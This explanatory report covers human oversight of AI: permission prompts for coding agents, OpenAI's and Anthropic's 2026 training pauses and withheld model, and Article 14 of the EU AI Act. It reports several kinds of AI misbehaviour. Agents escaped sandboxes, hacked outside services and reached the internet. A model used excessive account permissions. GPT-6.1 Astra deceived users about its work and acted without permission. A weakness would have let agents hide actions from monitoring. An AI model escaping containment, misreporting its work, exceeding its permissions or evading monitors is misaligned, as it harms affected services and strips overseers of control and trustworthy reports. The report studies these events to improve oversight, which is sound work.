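One likely reason is that people have opinions about plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A developer who wants a login page knows whether it should let people reset their passwords, but she may have no view on which command the agent should use to install the software the page needs.

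Plans are also easier to read. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a review of permission designs, found that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information. Most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives users much less.

The two rejection rates measure different things, though. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers another database, which doesn't show that she would notice a dangerous step. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in prompts but not in plans, so its test can't show which kind of review catches more dangerous steps.

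Approving a plan also doesn't settle how the agent will carry it out. An Anthropic employee once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. The automated check stopped it, but a plan to "set up billing access" would have looked fine to a reviewer.

Plan review seems best suited to misunderstandings, which are the most common problem. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command, but those commands may do the most damage, and they need a safeguard at the moment the agent acts.

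After a developer rejects a single command, a coding agent can still misunderstand what the developer wants. If the developer refuses to let it delete a folder, the agent may look for another way to remove the same files. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems let users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

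### Learned trust or fatigue

As developers gain experience with a coding agent, they more often let it work without asking for permission, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between an instruction from the user and its next stop.

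Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. On this reading, users have learned what the agent does well, so their trust is better calibrated.

But people who were simply tired of prompts could produce the same figures. Someone who has switched the prompts off can't reject a bad step in advance, so she has to interrupt the agent instead. Anthropic acknowledges two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, and the product's original settings pushed everyone to start with manual approval.

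The reasons users interrupt agents show little sign that they are watching for danger. They most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out. An interruption can redirect an agent that is spending ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it will usually come too late to stop a command that deletes files in under a second.

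If experience mainly taught people when to trust an agent, they should stay careful where mistakes would be worst. Wu and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. 21% of developers often let agents read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and outside tools. But developers working on safety-critical systems reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

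The drop during the sessions in Anthropic's test also fits fatigue better than learned trust, because a clearly dangerous command is no safer after 50 harmless ones. Both processes probably operate, in different people or in the same person on different days. Switching off prompts shows that a developer relies on the agent, but not why. She may have checked its work for months, or she may want to finish sooner. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. A tool that learned from a tired user's approvals would keep acting on them after she had rested.

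### Asking less often

OpenAI's Codex asks less often because it works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can edit certain files and run commands without permission. It needs approval only to go beyond those limits. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have needed a person's approval, but an automated reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

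Answering 720 prompts at five seconds each would take an hour. A developer who received only three could spend 20 minutes on each in the same time. But she would never see the 713 requests that the reviewer approved, and Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer does not guarantee security. The sandbox gives some protection even when both the reviewer and the developer make a mistake, because it limits what the agent can reach. Willison prefers this kind of protection, in which the agent has no access to data or tools that could cause serious harm.

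Another approach is to save human attention for the actions with the worst consequences. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* suggests that logging and a later check may be enough for low-risk steps, while high-impact actions generally need a preview or explicit approval. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, a study of people who use the agent OpenClaw, describes a user who already worked this way and kept a single rule, "nothing sends without a human". Users in that study objected less to being asked than to being asked again about something they had already approved.

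Anthropic still recommends that people personally review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a company's customers depend on. This is compatible with the poor results of its test, because such changes should be much rarer than ordinary commands, and the developer responsible has more to lose and more reason to investigate. But the test provides no evidence that people review these changes well, and Wu's findings on safety-critical work are discouraging. A prompt that explained what would change and whether anyone could undo it would at least give the reviewer a basis for deciding.

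In its February study, Anthropic advised against rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in this position, but the independent evidence also gives little reason to expect such rules to help much. If an automated check replaces the prompts, people instead have to monitor whether the check still works as agents and their tasks change. Few developers seem ready for this systemic oversight, since only 20% of those in Wu's survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

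## AI developers' decisions to pause or withhold models in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused or delayed some training, and OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had done badly in the company's own safety tests. AI developers have to oversee models that change with every round of training. Each developer is an organisation with managers, a board and investors, and it can pause training, withhold a finished model or carry on.

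### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down in August. In July, its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The other reason was Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the July incident. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI tightens controls*, from Rep. Lieu's office, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its rules. It therefore slowed Astra's development and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

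OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, immediately after the incident, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

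The incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which had concentrated on the work the company considered most dangerous and left out some other runs in which models used tools. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that later tests led it to believe the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, it already had adequate safeguards but had not applied them where it needed them. OpenAI also acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

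In the new monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default differs from permission prompts, which many developers simply approve. Even if OpenAI meets both targets, an agent could continue for an hour after the system first flags a concern. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

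These measures did not prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October.

During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. In a statement carried by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said the agents had escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. By this account, the pause was worthwhile, but OpenAI had probably restarted its largest run in August with some of those flaws still in place.

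OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on containment during training because it can't yet fully rely on models to behave as their developers intend (alignment). A model must pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before the public can.

### The model OpenAI did not release

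In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to a model it had launched less than a month earlier. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Jain said the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and was sometimes dishonest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

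Only weeks before, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date. In one set of tests, researchers gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a big improvement, but a limited number of tests can't rule out rare misbehaviour. A model that cheats 3% of the time would still get through 100 tests without cheating about once in 20 attempts. Astra's good results also didn't guarantee that GPT-6.1 Astra would behave as well.

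OpenAI gave up one version of the model but hopes to use the same base model for further training. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. A model that misreports its own work is both a safety problem and a bad product. The decision therefore shows that OpenAI's tests can lead it to stop a release, but not what the company would do about a dangerous model that customers liked.

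### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic initially said in August that it did not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, however, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

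A longer delay followed in the autumn, when Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It kept its existing models on sale. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the delay on 30 November in an essay covered by Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), according to a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

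### Thresholds, staged release and safety cases

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company's rules require stronger safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

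Applying this definition takes judgement. Astra scored 100% on one benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the material might have been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws and also asked experts to assess the model. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, 25 days after saying it couldn't rule this out. It had acted on the suspicion in August, so the safeguards did not have to wait for that conclusion.

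OpenAI mostly checks itself against these thresholds. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Ignoring a threshold could also have legal consequences, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers duties under California's law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act. But the framework's risk processes apply mainly to released models and only sometimes to internal use, whereas the July and September escapes happened during testing and research.

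Staged release means giving a model, or its most dangerous abilities, to a few people before many. OpenAI let a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work and planned to later give access to more people who defend computer systems. Starting with a small group limits the damage if a safeguard fails, and the early users may discover problems that the company missed. Staged release is also the easiest of these mechanisms for outsiders to check, because anyone with the public version can test what it refuses to do. A company that widened access too soon could withdraw it, though that would not undo an attack. Staged release does not protect against a model that escapes before anyone outside the company has used it.

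*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

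A company might claim that a model can't reach the internet during training, on the evidence that a team of agents tried for a week and failed. This evidence holds only while the model is no better at escaping than those agents, and training is meant to make it better, so the company has to test again as the model changes. OpenAI's guidelines recommend repeatedly attacking the containment with versions of the model taken from the training run, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also call for records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

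Under OpenAI's proposed safety principles for frontier AI training, several senior managers would review each run's safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, lists the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

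These powers and incentives are real, but they are all internal to the company. thezvi would like the board and technical staff to have vetoes too. He also argues that a model's attempt to do something forbidden should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Otherwise, a company with good containment could have no recorded incidents while its models became more inclined to escape.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

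Embedded evaluators from an independent organisation work inside an AI company with access to its models and systems. In September, according to the news agency ANI, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The arrangement gives outsiders much of the knowledge an overseer needs, but they have power only if they can stop a run or publish their findings without the company's permission.

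A pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, suggests what such access can achieve. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes. An evaluator who stays inside the company could check the fixes later, an advantage over a single visit.

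On 29 September, Donald Trump signed a White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding and said he would name someone to oversee it, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that ignored the accord would risk its reputation and the government's goodwill. An auditor who was free to publish could increase that risk by showing the public that the company had broken its word.

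### Whether the pauses show that internal oversight works

The case for internal oversight is that companies used their power to stop when doing so set them back. OpenAI slowed down Astra, as its rules required. It gave up nearly two weeks of training in September and a finished model soon afterwards, while Anthropic had a strong competing model on sale. OpenAI said the new security standards had already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". These companies clearly have causal power over their models, which is one of the conditions for an effective overseer.

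It is less clear whether developers notice problems early enough. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed escapes that its safeguards had failed to prevent. GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for internal oversight, because the company found the problem in testing before the public could use the model. But outsiders learn only about the pauses that a company announces, so OpenAI's published list doesn't show how often, if ever, its managers overruled safety objections.

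Critics also point out that companies can rewrite their commitments. Developers' safety policies commonly set conditions for halting development, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains, but also allow updates. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its safeguards. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic revised that policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is revising its rules too, though OpenAI has presented the changes as an extension of its safeguards.

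Anthropic's autumn delay doesn't fully support either side. The company had already loosened its promise and no incident forced it to delay, which suggests that its managers took the risk seriously. But outsiders can rely less on a voluntary delay than on a rule, because the same managers can decide differently next time.

Competition gives AI developers a reason not to pause alone. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it by pausing for six weeks. If a less careful rival then moved ahead, the pause might not make the world safer. In September, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI wanted outside restraint. Two days later, Siddiqui (2026) wrote in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*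 that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, which might be difficult to agree on. By November, OpenAI was proposing shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*.

Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. It wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment, but Anthropic presumably chose a shorter period when acting alone partly because of its rivals. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition matters.

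*Same Song, New Ticker*, a software writer's piece in Tech Trenches, questions whether outsiders can verify any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The company also decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The same objection applies to OpenAI's account of its September pause, which relies largely on OpenAI's reports of its own tests.

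Before its shares went on sale in November, Anthropic had to file a prospectus, in which it told investors that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus helps establish that Anthropic waited, but judging whether it waited long enough would take someone with access to the model and the security work, and no stake in the launch date.

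## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

AI developers can reverse their own decisions to pause, and no court can enforce the White House accord. By contrast, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems in the Act's "high-risk" category. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets stricter rules for systems that could do more harm.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device (Annex I of the Act), or it may have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, asylum or policing. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Article 14 would not normally apply to a coding agent, but it would probably apply to a model that selects benefit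 applications for review. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

*Better Together?*, by the lawyers Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (unrelated to the child-protection experiment of the same name), discusses empathy as a reason for the law to require a human, in addition to the familiar hopes of catching errors and having someone to hold accountable. A person can take circumstances into account, as when a teacher learns that a failing student is looking after younger siblings. That requires an overseer with time to ask questions.

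### What providers must build in

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the July 2026 version of the law, which has five paragraphs. The first requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" during use. The second sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The aim covers risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

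The third paragraph requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. A provider can build measures into the system (such as a stop button), identify measures for the deployer to carry out (say, giving each reviewer no more than 50 cases a day), or do both.

The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

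1. understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, and notice malfunctions and unexpected results;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

This list covers much of what Sterz and colleagues think an effective overseer needs. The first and third abilities amount to epistemic access, and the fourth and fifth to causal power. Awareness of automation bias may help with self-control, but a tired reviewer can know about the bias and still follow a wrong score. The list leaves out fitting intentions, which Sterz and colleagues also think an overseer needs. The fifth ability, intervening in or stopping the system, depends heavily on what the system does. A hiring tool can simply stop, but San Francisco's stalled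 robotaxis blocked emergency vehicles.

### Two people for a face match

The fifth paragraph adds a rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that compare faces on a camera feed with a database. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

How much a second person helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose that each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. Both will confirm only 9% if their mistakes are independent, but still 30% if the same lookalikes fool them both. Adding a second reviewer can also mean that more true matches are rejected. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of them, the pair will reject nearly 10%.

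The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes two ways to arrange such a check. The second person can review the first person's decision, or both can judge without knowing the other's decision, which keeps the first judgement from influencing the second. The word "separately" seems to fit the latter better, but the article does not explicitly forbid showing the second reviewer the first one's answer.

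The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. The best argument for this exception is that police sometimes have to act before a second trained reviewer is available. But in these settings a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception can remove the second check where a mistake would do the most damage. When police search recorded footage, Article 26 still prohibits them from basing a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the system's output.

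### What deployers must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, and employers must inform workers and their representatives before using one at work.

The requirement to give overseers authority could make a difference. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. The EDPS reports that advisers had the power to override it but had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. If a manager discouraged or prohibited overrides of a high-risk system, the organisation would probably be in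 breach of Article 26.

Deployers must also monitor the system's operation, which can include systemic oversight. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a hiring tool, because a small employer might need several years of decisions to notice a pattern of discrimination.

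The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened a related duty. The original Act required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The duty to assign competent overseers to high-risk systems is stricter.

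### Systems that change after sale

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43*, which gives the rules as they stood before the 2026 amendments, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a new software architecture and a new intended purpose as examples. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The FDA's predetermined change control plans work in much the same way.

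A system that learns from its overseers' decisions can reinforce its own mistakes, which was also a risk with the Dutch benefits model. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce such feedback loops as far as possible (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

Providers must also monitor their systems after sale. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, monitoring should let them correct problems in time, including those that emerge as a system learns. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

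The Omnibus also clarified an exemption for older systems. If a provider lawfully puts at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This spares companies from rebuilding products designed under earlier law. But it gives a provider a reason to leave an old design alone, even if drift has made it less accurate, because a significant redesign would make the system subject to the full requirements.

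### Later dates and missing standards

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Deployers' duties start on the same dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

The European Parliament and Council postponed the rules mainly because of delays in preparing technical standards and setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. A provider that follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without such a standard, each provider has to work out for itself what the law requires.

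Harmonised standards matter a great deal for Article 14 because it requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems but does not define the word. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and no limit on how many right answers they may overturn. In July 2025 Laux and Ruschemeier noted that no harmonised standard on awareness of automation bias had yet appeared, and a year later the delay led the EU to postpone the law. *Better Together?* reports that the International Organization for Standardization is developing guidelines on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. These would not create a legal presumption of conformity unless the EU adopted them as a harmonised standard.

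### What compliance could look like for a hiring tool

Suppose an employer buys a tool that scores job applications and suggests whom to interview, and a recruiter makes the decision. Hiring is in Annex III, so the tool is high-risk, but the provider can assess the tool's compliance itself. The Omnibus notes that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that can involve an outside assessor.

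To comply with Article 14, the provider might document how accurate the tool is for different groups and warn that it often misreads foreign qualifications. It might display each application beside its score, explain automation bias in the training material, and let the recruiter reject a score or switch the tool off. The employer would then choose and train recruiters, give them enough time, and tell them they may disagree with the tool. It would also keep the logs and inform applicants about the tool.

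An employer could do all this and still have ineffective oversight. The EDPS describes a study by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, in which 1,400 professionals took part in experiments on hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

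A log of overrides can't prove that oversight works. In a hypothetical example, a hiring tool is wrong about 10% of applicants. Overrides could appear in the logs of both a recruiter who reads applications carefully and one who changes some of the tool's suggestions at random to look independent.

| | Careful recruiter | Random recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the tool's errors caught | 60% | 10.5% |
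| Share of right suggestions overturned | 5% | 10.5% |
| Share of all suggestions overridden | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Final error rate | 8.5% | 18.4% |

A recruiter who overrides a tool carefully can reduce its errors, while one who overrides it equally often but at random can nearly double them. A very low override rate is more informative, but it isn't conclusive either. An audit cited by the European Data Protection Supervisor found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Whether that is too often depends on how many of the recommendations were right.

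Planting test cases would provide better evidence. The EDPS describes this practice in X-ray screening, where software inserts fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and tells the screener whether she caught them. An employer could mix invented applications with real ones and deliberately give some of the invented ones a wrong score, such as one that ignores a required qualification the applicant plainly has. It could then measure how many errors each recruiter caught.

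The test also needs many correct scores. If the careful recruiter overturned 7% of correct scores instead of 5%, the final error rate would be 10.3%, and the employer would get fewer errors without her review. A test with 100 correct scores could not reliably distinguish 5% from 7%, so the employer would need many hundreds, perhaps spread across several recruiters.

Such a test works for factual errors, but people can disagree about what a fair shortlist is. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that treats a tool as unfair if any group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If ten men and ten women apply and the tool selects four men and three women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails. But seven places can't be divided more evenly between the two groups, so no shortlist of seven could pass. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the same selection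 rates would be strong evidence of a real difference, although they would not show what caused it.

A recruiter handling one vacancy therefore can't do much to check fairness with this measure, so someone has to look across many vacancies. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the recruiter need not accept the provider's definition of fairness. Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights, and EU discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition.

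### Who must counter automation bias

Article 14 names automation bias but no other psychological bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first EU law to name any cognitive bias, and they found no explanation in its history for singling this one out.

Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the provider controls only some of the causes of that bias. The provider designs the interface and writes the instructions, while the deployer decides how many cases a person handles, how much training she gets and what happens to her if she makes a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers share the duty for the causes they control, because Article 26 requires overseers to be competent and properly supported. Their reading is sensible, but a deployer could dispute it because Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

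Another risk is that a provider will only put a warning about automation bias in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier consider this insufficient because Article 14 requires effective oversight, which means the measures must reduce the bias. Their argument is persuasive, since a warning protects people only if it changes how overseers behave. But a provider has some room to disagree, because the fourth paragraph only requires that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output.

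Because Article 14 names only automation bias, it could also encourage providers to make overseers too suspicious. To avoid a fine, a provider might constantly show recruiters doubts about the system's output, which would harm the employer and the applicants if recruiters then rejected good suggestions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law may be designed to favour this kind of mistake because it leaves decisions to humans, though that would make little difference to a qualified applicant whom a recruiter wrongly rejected.

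Automation bias would be difficult to prove in court. A recruiter who followed one bad score may have been biased, or she may have considered the application carefully and reached the same wrong conclusion. Researchers usually detect the bias by comparing many decisions in an experiment, which would be slow and expensive for a lawsuit. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions and records. Time stamps could help by showing, for example, that a recruiter approved 60 suggestions in five minutes, too quickly to have read the applications.

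Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have verified. This would let the rules improve without a new law. But findings conflict on several remedies, including explanations and asking people for their own answer first, so each side in a lawsuit might find an expert to support it. Laux and Ruschemeier consider testing each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but doubt that legislators would require it for every high-risk system, given the cost. Legislators could start with systems that handle thousands of cases, where the cost per decision would be small.

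An Annex III system can be exempt from the oversight duty if its provider decides that it poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias could give such a system more influence than its provider intended. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, but does not need an authority's approval first.

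### Whether the duty protects bad systems

Ben Green, whose analysis of oversight policies Sterz and colleagues cite, argued more fundamentally in 2022 that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer concerns about a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. This gives the public a false sense of security and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility.

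The EDPS gives an example that fits this criticism, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in several cases. Its providers assumed that doctors would catch the mistakes, but many lacked the time or understanding to challenge the system. The EDPS lists the belief that oversight can make up for a system's defects among twelve flawed assumptions about automated decisions.

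Several of the others concern abilities that Article 14 tells providers to enable. One is that explanations improve oversight, but in an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate. Others are that overseers know what to do and have the authority to do it. The EDPS recommends regular outside audits of how people use a system, including how much they depend on it and whether they have enough time. It does not conclude that oversight is useless.

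The AI Act partly addresses Green's concern. It requires human oversight alongside data quality, accuracy and risk management, so a provider can't lawfully sell an inaccurate system just because a person will check its output. But the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance with all of these requirements. If that assessment is too lenient, the recruiter may be the only protection left, which is the situation Green warned about.

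Green proposed institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. Johann Laux has made a related proposal, which the EDPS summarises. He would design oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or biased. His measures include fixed terms or rotation for supervisors, collective decisions and publication of test results.

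The first part of Green's proposal would fill the largest gap in Article 14, which contains no explicit duty to test whether people can oversee the system. The second part suits public agencies better than private employers. Voters have a claim to decide how the state selects families for investigation, but a public vote on every company's hiring software would be impractical. *Better Together?* similarly criticises the Act for lacking provisions for oversight at the level of the organisation and for not specifying how long oversight should last.

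### Blaming people who could not prevent the failure

A legal duty to appoint an overseer also creates someone to blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. Its main example is the Tempe crash, for which the driver faced criminal liability but Uber did not, although Uber had also contributed to it.

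They distinguish arrangements by how much a person's answers can change the result. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the system continue or stop it. In "endpoint action", the system does its work and the person then makes one real choice. In "involved interaction", the system asks the person for several decisions, and each can change what it does next. A route planner involves trivial monitoring if it offers a driver one route to accept or reject, endpoint action if it offers several routes, and involved interaction if the driver helps to decide the destination, the stops and the kind of road.

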